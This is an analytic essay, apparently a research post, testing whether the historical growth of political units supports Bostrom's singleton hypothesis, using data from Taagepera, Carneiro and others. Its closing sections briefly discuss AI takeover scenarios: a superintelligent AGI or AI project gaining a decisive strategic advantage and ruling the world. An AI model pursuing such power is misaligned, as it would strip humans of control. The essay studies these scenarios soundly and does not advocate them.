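Assadi's remaining condition, a strong advantage for defense, is the only one that would let each power ignore the others and remain fully independent. Before ships could cross the open ocean, farmers couldn't reach some of the islands where hunter-gatherers lived, so the islanders could keep their way of life without having to compete. Distance might protect space settlements in the same way.

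Assadi doesn't estimate how likely any of the conditions are. He gives a formula into which readers can put their own estimates:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

The formula assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail, and it leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. With invented probabilities of 60, 70 and 50 percent, the result is at least 21 percent. For three equal probabilities to give 1 percent, each would have to be about 22 percent. One would then have to be nearly 80 percent confident of a world government, of strong coordination if there were no world government, and of a defensive advantage if there were neither.

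This differs from the probability of a multipolar outcome, because a strong defensive advantage would make an evolutionary future less likely but would also make it easier for independent powers to survive. Someone who expected such an advantage could therefore be confident that power would stay divided and that competition would not decide how everyone lived.

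## Whether political integration has grown, and how to measure it

The trend argument depends on political units having grown, and Bostrom's list of bands, chiefdoms, city-states and nation states suggests that they have. In an endnote to chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, he says it isn't obvious how best to measure global political integration. A hunter-gatherer tribe might have joined a hundred people into one decision-making body, while the largest states today have more than a billion, an increase of seven orders of magnitude (ten million times). One more order of magnitude would take in the whole world. But far fewer people were alive when tribes were the largest units. Bostrom suggests that a tribe might have contained as much as a thousandth of humanity, in which case the largest unit's share of the world population has grown by as little as two orders of magnitude.

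He thinks the share is the better measure, partly because machine intelligence might cause a population explosion of digital minds. Suppose the world contains ten trillion minds, and the largest state has ten billion of them. That state would have more members than there are people alive today, but only a thousandth of the total, the same share as the tribe. This would look like enormous progress toward a singleton if measured by head count. The share also has a fixed end point, because a state that governs everyone has 100 percent however many people there are.

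The largest state today has a little under a fifth of humanity, so it would have to become more than five times as large to include everyone. This remaining distance is the same whether we measure the state by head count or by share of the world's population, but the distance already covered is not. On a logarithmic scale, we have come about nine-tenths of the way by head count and three-quarters by share.

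Bostrom's two orders of magnitude are a minimum, because a hundred people are a thousandth of humanity only if humanity numbers 100,000. The political scientist Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, puts the world population at around 14 million in about 3200 BC, when the first states were forming. A group of a hundred would then have been one part in 140,000 of humanity, and the share in today's largest states would be more than four orders of magnitude larger. As long as the population grew but people stayed in small groups, each group's share of humanity shrank.

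### The largest state's share of humanity

These shares are hard to calculate for the distant past, mainly because nobody knows how many people were alive. A Han Chinese census in AD 2 recorded 59.6 million people. Nemčok and Taagepera, in *World population boom and stall*, put the world population at 170 million in 250 BC, followed by a slight decline and centuries of stagnation. Other estimates for the first century go up to about 300 million. Han China could therefore have had anywhere from a fifth to more than a third of the world's population.

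The Roman Empire and Han China plausibly each had about a quarter of the world's people in the middle of the second century. The historian Scheidel (2009) says in *Rome and China* that the two empires had broadly comparable populations and together contained up to half of humanity. Rome alone may have had 65 to 75 million people. That would be around 40 percent of humanity if the world had only 170 million, but the two empires together would then have had at least two-thirds, which is more than Scheidel's estimate allows.

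Estimates for Qing China around 1800 agree better. Taagepera relies on an atlas of population history that puts 37 percent of the world's people in the territory of present-day China in 1800. Seasia's *The Largest Empires in History by Share of World's Population* (2025) puts the Qing share at about 36 percent of a world population of 1.04 billion in 1820. Popular rankings like this one may rely on the same few historical estimates, so their agreement adds little support. A lower estimate of 330 million Qing subjects, in a world of one billion, would make the share 33 percent.

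The British Empire is harder to judge from a map. Random Lives' *What was the biggest state?* (2026) points out that Canada and Australia made up much of its area, but the vast majority of its subjects lived in India. At its height in the 1920s, the empire had roughly 400 to 500 million of the world's approximately two billion people.

India overtook China as the most populous country in 2023 and has about 1.45 billion people. *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) says that India's density is approaching 500 people per square kilometer. As a rough check, multiplying this by India's area of about 3.2 million square kilometers gives somewhat under 1.6 billion people, or at most 19 percent of the world's 8.2 billion.

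| State | Date | Approximate share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt at its unification | 3000 BC | 7–10% |
| Han China | AD 2 | 20–35% |
| Roman Empire | AD 150 | 22–30% |
| Tang China | AD 800 | 23% |
| Qing China | 1800–1820 | 33–37% |
| British Empire | 1920s | 20–25% |
| China | 1995 | 21% |
| India | Today | 18–19% |

The largest state's share of the world's population clearly grew between the first Egyptian kings and the Han emperors. Over the last two thousand years it has gone up and down without any lasting rise. Vivid Maps' *Largest empires by the percentage of the global population* gives 33 percent for Northern Song China in 1100, 31 percent for the Mongols in 1290 and 28 percent for Ming China in 1600, but the list dates the Roman Empire to 1500, so its figures are not fully reliable. Over the last two hundred years the share has fallen by about half.

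The combined share of the world's population living in the few largest states shows a similar pattern. Nemčok and Taagepera say that around AD 100 the Han, Roman and Kushan empires (the last in Central Asia and northern India) governed more than half of the world's people. It now takes about seven states to reach half.

Much of the fall since 1800 has little to do with politics. China still governs most of the Qing territory, but the population of the rest of the world has grown faster since the nineteenth century. This is a weakness of the measure, since a state's share of world population can change through birth rates alone, without any change in territory. The share also doesn't reflect how closely a government controls its people. A Han peasant who saw a tax collector once a year counts as much as a modern citizen whose government records her income, travel and schooling. Someone could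 reasonably claim that integration has increased since Roman times because states do much more, but that is a different trend from the one in Bostrom's endnote.

### Counting independent units

The number of independent units has changed much more steeply. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Carneiro estimates that the world had about half a million of them in 1500 BC, mostly villages. It now has 193. He calls the decline almost irresistible and says it would clearly end in the political unification of the world.

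In earlier work, which Taagepera cites, Carneiro estimated that the number of political units rose from fewer than 200,000 around 9000 BC to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC, and only then began to fall. The number rose because villages that grew too large split in two. Carneiro thinks villages kept splitting after the peak, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones appeared.

He attributes this to war in places where the losers had nowhere to go. In the Amazon forest, a defeated village could move away and plant crops elsewhere, so fighting spread villages out. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, the losers had to stay and submit. The winners built chiefdoms of several villages, and stronger chiefdoms conquered weaker ones until some valleys had a single ruler.

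All the early numbers are educated guesses. In *More People and Yet Fewer States*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) say that the number of tribes and states fell from tens of thousands to a few hundred over 5,000 years. This implies a starting number perhaps a tenth of Carneiro's, but both estimates show a decline.

The main thing a count of political units leaves out is their size. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, counts as much as India. If the hundred smallest states joined their neighbors, the count would fall by half, but hardly anyone would have a new government. Most of the historical decline likewise happened as states absorbed villages of a hundred or so people. That decline shows that almost everyone now lives in a state, but it is a poor guide to whether the large states are merging with each other.

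### Land and the effective number of states

Taagepera tries to solve this problem with a measure that political scientists also use for party systems. If each state has a share sᵢ of the world's land, then the effective number of states is

N = 1 / Σsᵢ².

When all the shares are equal, N is the number of states. Otherwise, larger states count for more. Four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land give N = 3, because they are about as concentrated as three equal states. A world state would give N = 1. The formula works equally well with shares of population.

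Taagepera measured the areas of political units since 3000 BC from the colored patches in historical atlases. He assumed that blank areas belonged to small groups, which barely affect N. This method lets him compare very different periods, but a colored patch may exaggerate how much of a region an ancient king governed.

Measured by land area, political units have become much more concentrated. The effective number may have been as high as a million before the first states, though Taagepera calls this figure extremely rough and says 100,000 is possible. It stayed at or above 8,000 until about 650 BC, fell to 1,300 or lower by 500 BC, and has not risen above that since. Since 1800 it has stayed below 30, with a low of 9 in 1925.

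The size of the largest state grew in the same period. Before 600 BC, the largest state usually covered between 0.3 and 1 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica. Persia under the Achaemenid kings reached 4 percent, the Mongol Empire 18 percent and the British Empire 27 percent. Taagepera attributes the jump around 600 BC to better ways of governing at a distance, such as Persian relay stations for messengers and moving officials before they could build a local following. Another jump, after 1600, followed the magnetic compass and later the telegraph. *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) also connects the jumps to how fast messages could travel.

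Measured by population, the effective number of polities fell from about a thousand to about 5 around AD 100, and Taagepera describes it as "essentially stationary" since then. It was back down to about 5 after 1800 and had risen to 15 by 1995.

Over the last nineteen centuries, the world's land has become much more concentrated in fewer states, but its population has not. This is partly because states claimed places where few people lived. Much of the Mongol Empire was steppe, and much of the British Empire was Canadian tundra and Australian desert. Russia, the largest state today, has 13 percent of the world's land but a far smaller share of its population. Taagepera notes that states have now divided up nearly all such land, so a state that sets a new record for area will have to take territory from another state or merge with one.

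Neither version of N measures power. In 1975, N was 21 by land and 14 by population but only 10 by gross national product, so wealth was more concentrated than land or population. Taagepera couldn't extend the wealth figures far into the past because estimates for ancient economies are too speculative.

Size also does not show how long a state lasts. Among 78 major states that had already risen and fallen, the median state spent 130 years at more than half its maximum size, and this median has not changed in 5,000 years. Such figures depend on when historians decide that one state has ended and another begun. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) observes that we treat Rome and Byzantium as one long history but each Chinese dynasty as a separate state. Taagepera counts successive regimes on the same territory as one state if the gap between them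 was short enough. By this rule, the Ming are separate from the Mongol rulers they replaced, but China from the Manchu conquest to the present is a single state. The choice of where to divide states affects durations a good deal but has very little effect on the size of the largest state in a given year.

### The powers of international bodies

Bostrom adds in his endnote that we should also consider global institutions and networks of collaboration outside formal states. None of the measures so far include these. A country that joins the European Union or signs a treaty on the ozone layer still counts as one independent state with the same land and population.

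Counting international organizations would strengthen the case for a trend. In 1850 there were almost no permanent ones, while by 1914 there were about 450. The League of Nations never had more than 58 members, and nearly every state now belongs to the United Nations. But the number of bodies and members is a poor measure of integration in Bostrom's sense, because no number of purely advisory organizations amounts to one that can give orders. A more useful measure would be which decisions a body can make against a member's wishes, and what happens to a member that disobeys. By this measure, the UN has advanced much less than its membership suggests, because it can't levy taxes and the permanent members of its Security Council have vetoes.

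The European Union goes further, because its members have given up separate trade policies and many have given up their own currencies. But even a complete merger would barely change the world figures. If the fifteen countries in the Union in 1995 had become one state, the effective number of states by population would have fallen from 15 to about 14.

There is also no agreed way to measure how much integration such powers represent. A common currency might count as more or less integration than a common court, and a power that members can take back by leaving, as Britain did in 2020, counts for less than it appears to on paper. Anyone who relies on international bodies to continue the trend is therefore switching to a different measure at the point where the older ones stop showing growth.

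### The growth in the number of states since 1945

The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193, mostly because European empires and then the Soviet Union broke up. The effective number of states by land rose from 9 in 1925 to 24 in 1995. In a short note on Taagepera and Nemčok's 2024 book, the political scientist Gleditsch wishes it had discussed the norm against conquest that took hold after 1945. Large states have gained little territory since then, except through a handful of mergers, and he considers new breakups more likely than major expansions. Taagepera expects the damage to the trend to be limited. He calculates that the effective number by land would stay below 30 even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. When the website Big Think raised the subject, Bostrom replied that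 decades are too short a window to judge such a trend. That is fair for land, because the series covers 5,000 years and has had larger reversals before. But it doesn't explain why the largest state's share of the world's population is no higher than it was two thousand years ago.

### When the curves reach a single state

Several scholars have extrapolated one of these measures to estimate when only one state would be left. Taagepera credits Hart (1945), who plotted the record sizes of land empires, with pioneering the use of historical maps for this purpose, but reports no estimated date from him. Taagepera reports dates from Naroll (1967), Marano (1973) and Carneiro (1978), and adds his own.

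Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, coded political integration in all 289 cases from a standard outline of archaeological traditions. They found that integration had risen along a quadratic curve over 12,000 years. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, combine the effective number of states with the size of the largest state, each measured by both land area and population.

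| Forecast | Data | Curve or main assumption | Date of a world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naroll | Historical empires | There will always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Carneiro | Number of independent units | Continued decline to one | About 2300 |
| Marano | Area of the largest empire | Exponential | About 3500 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by land | Exponential | About 3800 |
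| Taagepera | Effective number by population | Exponential | About 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | 289 archaeological cases | Quadratic | Likely by 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Four measures of land and population | Exponential | 3700 to 5300, combined date 4600 |

The dates range from 2200 to 5300, so the longest wait is almost twenty times the shortest. The two early dates depend on assumptions that have not held up well. Naroll assumed that there would always be a state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up 24 years later. Russia, now the largest state, has about three-quarters of the Soviet Union's area. Taagepera remarks that someone could have made the same assumption about the British Empire seventy years before.

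For Carneiro's count of political units to reach one by 2300, it would have to fall about eight times as fast after 2005 as it did before. Between 1500 BC and 2005, the count fell from half a million to 193, an average of about 0.22 percent a year. At that rate it would reach one in about 4350, and the number of states has recently been rising. In an interview published with his lecture, Carneiro called the trend irresistible but said a world state, if it happens, would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

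Taagepera's forecasts are more careful, and he gives enough detail to check them. His curves are

N(land) = 1300 × e^(−0.0019t) and N(population) = 31 × e^(−0.0008t),

where t is the year AD. The effective number of states halves about every 365 years by land and every 870 years by population. The curve for land accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the data and gives 29 for 1995, quite close to the actual figure of 24.

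The curve for population fits less well, accounting for 68 percent of the variation. For AD 100, under the Han and Roman emperors, it gives about 29, but the actual figure was about 5, so the world was far more integrated than the curve predicts. For 1995 it gives about 6, but the actual figure was 15, so the world was much less integrated than predicted. The slope comes largely from the three thousand years before AD 100, when the first large states formed. A curve fitted only to the last nineteen centuries would have hardly any slope and so would give no date.

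Taagepera reaches a joint date of about 4000 by assuming that the effective numbers by land and by population must fall to one at the same time, since a state that has all the land also has all the people. He also expects the number by population to be roughly the square root of the number by land, because large states tend to form where people already are. This holds fairly well for the fitted curves, but not for the world of 1995. The number by land was then 24, which has a square root of about 5, but the actual number by population was three times that.

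Any single date also leaves out how widely the data vary. All of Taagepera's figures for land are within a factor of ten of his curve, and the lower edge of that band reaches a single state around the year 2600. He concludes that a world state is highly unlikely to appear even briefly before then. A world with two equal states could occur briefly by 2200 but does not become as likely as not until 3400. In their 2024 book, Taagepera and Nemčok consider a world state highly unlikely much before 3000. They add in *The Future of the Super-Cancer of the Biosphere*, the chapter on humanity's effect on other life, that the projection becomes moot if our damage to the biosphere drives us extinct.

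They insist that projections are not predictions. In 1997, Taagepera had similarly called all such extrapolations highly speculative until someone quantified the mechanisms behind the trend, which he had not done.

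## Whether a past trend supports the final step

Even if political units had grown steadily by every measure, the trend argument would be incomplete without a reason to expect that the causes of past growth will keep enlarging them until only one is left.

### Trends and laws

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked historicism, which he defined as the belief that history follows laws or patterns from which we can predict humanity's future. He argued that historicists confuse trends with laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a scientific law is universal, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. A trend may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so nobody can base a prediction on the trend alone.

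Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* repeats Popper's example of a breaking thread. To explain why the thread broke, we need a law (threads of this kind break under more than a pound) and some initial conditions (somebody hung two pounds on this one). To explain why states grew, we would likewise need a law about when larger units replace smaller ones and facts about the weapons, roads and harvests of the time, but Bostrom's list of stages contains neither.

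Popper also doubted that we could discover such a law by studying history as a whole, because it has happened only once. Someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not foresee that it would become a butterfly. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither.

Popper accepted that we can explain some trends. To find out what a trend depends on, he recommended imagining circumstances in which it would disappear. Marx, for example, described a tendency for societies to accumulate means of production, and Popper pointed out that it would hardly continue if the population were shrinking rapidly.

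The trend toward larger political units depended on several conditions, some of which may not hold for the final step. The number of units fell mainly because states absorbed bands and villages, and hardly any independent ones are left. Large states grew by conquest, which is far more dangerous when the victim has nuclear weapons. Rulers also learned to govern at a distance, and AI could well make that easier. In Carneiro's theory, the losers of a war submitted because they had nowhere else to go. That is true of the Earth as a whole, but it might not be true of people who could leave it. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, observes that we can never be certain we have considered all the conditions a trend depends on, so we can't say how long it will last.

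Popper also argued that we can't predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on what people discover, and we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. The compass, the telegraph and nuclear weapons all changed how large a state could become or how safely it could expand. Someone in 1500 extrapolating the size of empires could not have allowed for the telegraph or nuclear weapons, and AI may change these conditions just as much.

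In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Masrani uses Popper against present-day forecasters and describes a reply by Max Daniel of the Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel notes that climatologists make useful predictions many decades ahead. He thinks AI forecasters can do something similar by saying what would happen if a trend continued, such as the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Masrani answers that climate predictions rest on physical laws, but no law guarantees better chips.

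Masrani is right about the difference, but Popper explicitly allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, and the trend argument can take that form. If states can still absorb one another, if governing at a distance keeps getting easier, and if nobody can move out of reach, political units will probably keep growing. This is a reasonable claim, and most of the disagreement is then about whether the three conditions hold.

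The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hudelson's objection that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible. Carneiro's theory is a good candidate for such a law because he drew on more than one history, comparing the valleys of Peru with the Amazon. But no two chiefdoms in those valleys could each destroy the other within hours, as nuclear powers can, so even a sound law about the valleys may not hold for nuclear powers.

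The philosopher Marcuse complained in *Historical Laws* that he often couldn't identify anyone who held the theory Popper was attacking. Carneiro comes close to holding it when he calls the decline in the number of political units almost irresistible, but Bostrom says only that a singleton is more likely than not. A trend can be evidence that an outcome is likely without being a law, just as fifty years of rising prices are a good reason to expect prices to rise next year. Popper's objection is therefore very damaging to the claim that history must end in a singleton but less so to Bostrom's claim, though Bostrom would still have to show that the conditions behind the trend are likely to last.

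### Luck and selection

Bostrom had warned against a similar inference shortly before he made the trend argument. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he describes a long trend toward greater complexity, knowledge and coordinated organization, and cites the same book by Wright. He then criticizes what he calls the Panglossian view, that this record gives us good grounds to expect further biological or technological evolution to go in desirable directions. He objects that much past progress may have been luck, and that even if it wasn't, nothing guarantees that it will continue.

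The two papers are consistent, because the Panglossian view is about whether the future will be good, and a singleton could be good or terrible. In the 2004 paper, Bostrom assumes that complexity will keep increasing and asks how everything we value might disappear anyway. But he objects to reasoning from a past trend, and his objections may also apply to the size of states.

He supports the point about luck with an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because we can only observe a world that has observers in it. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it begins, before any observers evolve. All observers would then live on the few lucky planets and see a long record of success. They would see the same record if life nearly always succeeded, so they can't tell from the record which is true.

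This effect is much weaker for states. Observers can exist only on a planet where life survived, but they can exist without large states, as hunter-gatherers did for many thousands of years. If political units usually stayed small, most observers would see small ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligent species form large states 90 percent of the time if there is a strong tendency toward them and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing large states, be 90 percent confident of the strong tendency. Someone equally unsure whether there is a strong tendency for intelligent life to arise should stay at 50 percent, because every observer sees that it arose.

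Some selection bias may remain, because people who write theories of world order usually need libraries and spare time, which large societies are more likely to provide. Most of these writers would therefore see large states around them even if such states were rare. The historical record also can't include a rivalry that wiped out humanity, since nobody would be left to study it, so growth through war may look safer than it is.

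Luck could also matter without any selection effect, and it is a more serious worry for the recent steps than for the early ones. States arose independently in Egypt and Peru, which would be a strange coincidence if nothing favored larger units. But the League of Nations, the United Nations and the European Union all followed wars that might have gone differently. They also arose within a single century in one connected world, so we have no independent cases to compare them with.

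Bostrom's point about continuation applies in full, as his discussion of income shows. Malthus argued that population growth would hold down living standards, and the last two hundred years seem to have refuted him, because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom's explanation is that many people want fewer children than they could support, and that a newborn takes about 15 years to mature. Neither need be true of digital minds, whose population might double in days or less. Unless somebody limited the copying, they would soon earn barely enough to pay for their own running, as in Shulman's account of emulations. The two-century trend would then end because a new kind of worker had joined the economy.

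States have also consisted of people so far. People's reasons for obeying a government, or for breaking away from one, might not apply to digital minds. This difference could make political units grow faster or remove the reasons for having large ones.

A forecast can be probable without being guaranteed, so the 2004 paper is no reason to reject the singleton hypothesis. But it does raise the question of how strongly a trend supports the hypothesis when its continuation isn't guaranteed, which Bostrom doesn't answer in either paper.

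### Growth without a drive

Records can also keep rising when nothing is pushing them up. In *Full House* (1996), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued this about the evolution of life, which he compared to a drunkard staggering at random beside a wall. The drunkard can't walk through the wall, so he tends to end up farther from it, even though he isn't trying to. Life began close to the minimum possible complexity, so random changes could spread it only toward greater complexity. According to *Stephen Jay Gould and Progress* (Broderick, 1997), most life stayed simple, and humans reached the far end of the range without any drive toward complexity.

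Rocha's (1998) review of the book gives an economic version. Everyone in a group starts on unemployment benefit, the lowest possible income. Each new job is as likely to pay less than the last as to pay more, except that nobody can fall below the benefit. The average and highest incomes both rise, although the most common income is still the benefit.

Political units might behave in the same way. Suppose there are 1,024 bands of 100 people, and no smaller group can survive. In each period, a unit is equally likely to double or halve in size, but a unit of 100 that would have halved stays at 100. The middle column below gives the expected number of units of each size after ten periods. The last column gives the same figures when there is a drive toward larger units, with each unit having a 60 percent chance of doubling.

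| People in the unit | Units, with equal chances | Units, with a 60% chance of doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 252 | 120 |
| 200–400 | 420 | 323 |
| 800–1,600 | 240 | 314 |
| 3,200–6,400 | 90 | 190 |
| 12,800–25,600 | 20 | 67 |
| 51,200–102,400 | 2 | 10 |

With equal chances, we should still expect about one unit to grow from 100 people to 102,400. A historian who recorded only the largest unit in each period would see its size double ten times in a row and might reasonably conclude that something was pushing units to grow. But the largest size is about the same in both columns, so a list of the largest units, such as Bostrom's bands, chiefdoms and states, can't show whether anything was.

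To tell the two apart, we need data on all the units. Rocha describes three tests proposed by the biologist Daniel McShea. The easiest is to check whether the smallest size stays common, as bacteria have, which we should expect if there is no drive. The second is to follow individual lineages and see whether descendants tend to be more complex than their ancestors. The third is to look only at cases far from the lower limit, where the limit can't be pushing them up, and see whether they still tend toward greater complexity. McShea applied these tests to the backbones of mammals and found no sign of a drive, though Rocha considers such evidence anecdotal at best because the fossil record is so limited.

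By the first test, there was clearly a drive behind the growth of states. Bands of a hundred people were once normal, but almost nobody now lives in an independent one, and even Tuvalu is far larger. The second test would require following many states from century to century and counting how often they grew and how often they shrank. We can't use Taagepera's 78 major states for this, because he picked cases that had already risen and fallen. The result of the third test is mixed. The largest states came to cover much more land, but the largest state's share of the world's population is no higher than it was two thousand years ago. Overall, there is good evidence of a drive that removed very small units, but much less of one that makes large states combine, which the final step would require, whether by merger or conquest.

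Gould would not have used his argument against the trend in human organization. Rocha reports that Gould made an exception for culture, because parents and teachers can pass on what they have learned, while organisms inherit only genes. Cultures can also combine, as when the Japanese quickly adopted firearms from the Portuguese, while separate species stay separate. Rocha replies that some species have merged too, since the mitochondria in our cells descend from organisms that once lived independently. But Gould's contrast still applies to states, which can unite and copy each other's methods of government.

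His exception supports the trend argument less than it seems to. Culture may well accumulate useful inventions, but an invention that anyone can copy is as useful to a small state as to a large one. Japan, for example, adopted Portuguese firearms without becoming part of Portugal's empire.

### Why the last step is different

Wright, Wendt and Carneiro all argue that competition between neighbors plays a large part in making political units bigger, and a singleton would have no neighbors. Assadi says that many entities have competed throughout human and pre-human history, and considers this a simpler observation than any trend.

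Competition could still bring about the final step. If only two great powers were left, each would have a very dangerous rival, and one might conquer the other. Competition has a harder time explaining a union by agreement, because states have often united against a common enemy, and the whole world has none unless it encounters extraterrestrials. Wendt answers that a world state could define itself against its own violent past, which is possible but has little historical precedent.

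Whether a world state would last is even less certain. Fear of outsiders helps to hold a state together, and a world state would have no outsiders, so its regions might have less reason to stay in it. But rebels would have no foreign government to arm them, and no foreign army could take advantage of a civil war. History can't show which effect would be stronger, because there has never been a world state.

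This matters because uniting the world would not be enough. A singleton has to be able to prevent every threat to its supremacy, and no state has ever been able to do that. Suppose that a world state were as fragile as Taagepera's 78 major states, with their median of 130 years. If the risk of decline were constant, only about one world state in two hundred would last a thousand years:

2^(−1000/130) ≈ 0.5 percent.

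The real figure might be much higher, since many of those states lost territory to rivals, and a world state would have no rivals. But the growth of empires is evidence about how far a government can extend its rule, not about whether it can make itself safe forever.

Bostrom argues in his 2004 paper that, for safety, a stable singleton would need to have no outside competitors and to manage its own affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. To do this, it would probably have to control which kinds of agents multiplied, for example by taxing some kinds more heavily and banning the most dangerous. A single country could not do this for long, because if it sacrificed productivity for other values, countries that didn't would overtake it. Competition selected which states survived in the past. A singleton would have to control that selection, which is a very different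 task from governing a larger territory.

The latest items on Bostrom's list are not much closer to having this power. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds its help from those it finds building nuclear weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It can't use force against a country willing to go without its help. A chiefdom could punish a village it had absorbed, so international bodies are doubtful evidence that the same process is continuing.

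Assadi also makes the best reply to these objections. For most of history, the technology for a world government that could solve global coordination problems did not exist, so it is not surprising that nobody created one. AGI could change this. Empires have often changed course when a ruler died and the successor had different aims. AGI systems need not age, and their owners could keep copies of them and might be able to restore an earlier version if their goals drifted. A government that relied on such systems could perhaps keep the same aims indefinitely.

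This is a good reason not to treat the fall of past empires as proof that a singleton would fall too. But if the past is a poor guide to a world with AGI, then the growth of past states is also weaker evidence that a singleton will form.

### Centuries and decades

The integration trend is also far slower than the changes people expect from AI. On Taagepera's fitted curves, the effective number of states would fall over the next twenty years by less than 4 percent measured by land area and less than 2 percent measured by population. By land area, he calculated 24 effective states for 1995, and a fall of that size would reduce them to about 23.

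A crude rule due to the mathematician Laplace shows how much the time scale matters. If something has happened on s of n occasions, and we know nothing else about it, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Bostrom's list contains about four steps up, from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. If we count these as four successes in four trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another step at 5/6, or 83 percent. But states have existed for about fifty centuries without producing a world state. If we count each century as a failed trial, the same rule puts the chance of a world state in the next century at 1/52, or about 2 percent. Both calculations assume that past and future cases are alike, which is doubtful, so neither estimate is very reliable. They are compatible, though, because the first sets no deadline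 for the next step and the second covers only the next century.

A defender of the trend argument can reply that the pace of the trend may change. Assadi thinks it would be unwise to rule out another acceleration in economic growth like the one that came with industrialization. If AI sped up everything else, perhaps states would also merge faster.

The Industrial Revolution provides a rough test of this reply. Hanson estimates that it made economic growth about 60 times faster. If political integration had sped up as much, the effective number of states by land would have halved every six years instead of every 365. That number was below 30 in 1800, so there would have been a single state by about 1830. In fact, it fell to 9 by 1925, at the height of the European empires, and was back up to 24 by 1995. Industry helped a few countries conquer territory very quickly, but most of that territory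 was independent again within decades.

Bostrom remarks that decades are too short a window to judge the trend. If he is right, the trend is also weak evidence about the next few decades, and a forecast for that period must base its timing on other evidence.

Faster technological change might even weaken the process that made states larger, because competition needs time to favor one kind of institution over another. Farming took thousands of years to displace hunting and gathering, and the advantages of farming societies stayed much the same throughout. Assadi thinks technology has recently changed too fast for this kind of selection to run to completion, because an institution that is advantageous at one level of technology may not be at the next. He expects that selection could become powerful again if technological progress slows or stops. The pressure toward larger units might then return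 only after the rapid changes that most AI forecasts are about.

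## How much of the forecast rests on the trend

Someone could accept every objection to the trend argument and still expect a singleton, because many of the forecasts don't depend on it. To find out which ones do, we can remove the trend from each argument and see what conclusion remains, then put it back and remove AI. Both tests are needed because either the trend or AI might be enough to support a forecast on its own, in which case removing only one would make it look irrelevant.

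### Bostrom's note and his book

In his note on singletons, Bostrom gives several reasons for the singleton hypothesis besides the trend, including better surveillance and communication, a possible decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology, and a growing need to prevent arms races. But these are mostly reasons why a singleton might form in the future. Apart from the founding of the League of Nations and the UN, the trend is his only evidence that the world has been moving toward one.

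Removing either the trend or AI would weaken Bostrom's case for a singleton, but the other would still support it, along with nanotechnology and treaties. The trend therefore supports the hypothesis without being a necessary premise. Bostrom never says how confident he would be without the trend, so we can't tell how much support it gives.

Alex_Altair and colleagues say Bostrom's trend runs through the history of life as well as human history, while his note begins with hunter-gatherer bands. The longer history contains more steps, but cells didn't agree to join into bodies, so those steps are less like a union of states. They also took billions of years, which makes the trend even less useful for predicting dates. The wiki entry says an AGI that had gone through an intelligence explosion could become a singleton, as could a world government with mind control and surveillance, but neither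 would need the trend to do so.

Bostrom relies on the trend even less in *Superintelligence*. He mentions it in chapter 11, but none of the mechanisms he describes depends on it, and nearly all of them depend on machine intelligence.

### Tegmark's growing hierarchies

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) gives the trend a larger role and explains it with the game-theoretic idea of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. The two villages that needed a levee gain from an authority that punishes cheats, and so do the cells of a body, whose immune system kills cancerous cells. But the arrangement is stable only if obeying is worthwhile, and citizens may overthrow a government that gives them too little in return.

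In Tegmark's account, technology keeps making larger arrangements of this kind possible. Once cells could signal to their neighbors, small multicellular organisms could exist. Nervous and circulatory systems allowed large animals, language allowed villages, and later inventions allowed the empires of antiquity. He calls globalization the latest example of a trend billions of years old. He thinks superintelligent AI might eventually allow coordination across galaxies.

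He also describes a force that works against central control. Coordinating over long distances is wasteful when nobody needs to do it. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back. A small AI that performs one operation every billionth of a second would complete 100 million operations while it waited. If each operation felt as long to the AI as a tenth of a second feels to us, the wait would feel like about four months. An AI running the planet would therefore have to leave most decisions to local AIs. An exchange of messages with the Andromeda galaxy would take more than five million years.

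This doesn't rule out a singleton, which only has to control the major features of its domain. But a ruler that delegates most decisions has to be sure that those who make them will stay loyal. Tegmark calls this the AI's self-control problem, and says we don't know how large a system an AI could control, even with a decisive strategic advantage.

Without the history, Tegmark could still expect better communication to produce larger political units, but he would have less evidence that it had ever done so. The trend therefore supports his expectation of wider coordination. His account of how one project might take over the world does not rely on the trend; it depends on the speed of the takeoff. If progress took decades, competitors would offer similar AI services and drive their price down to almost nothing, so no project could earn enough to buy its way to power.

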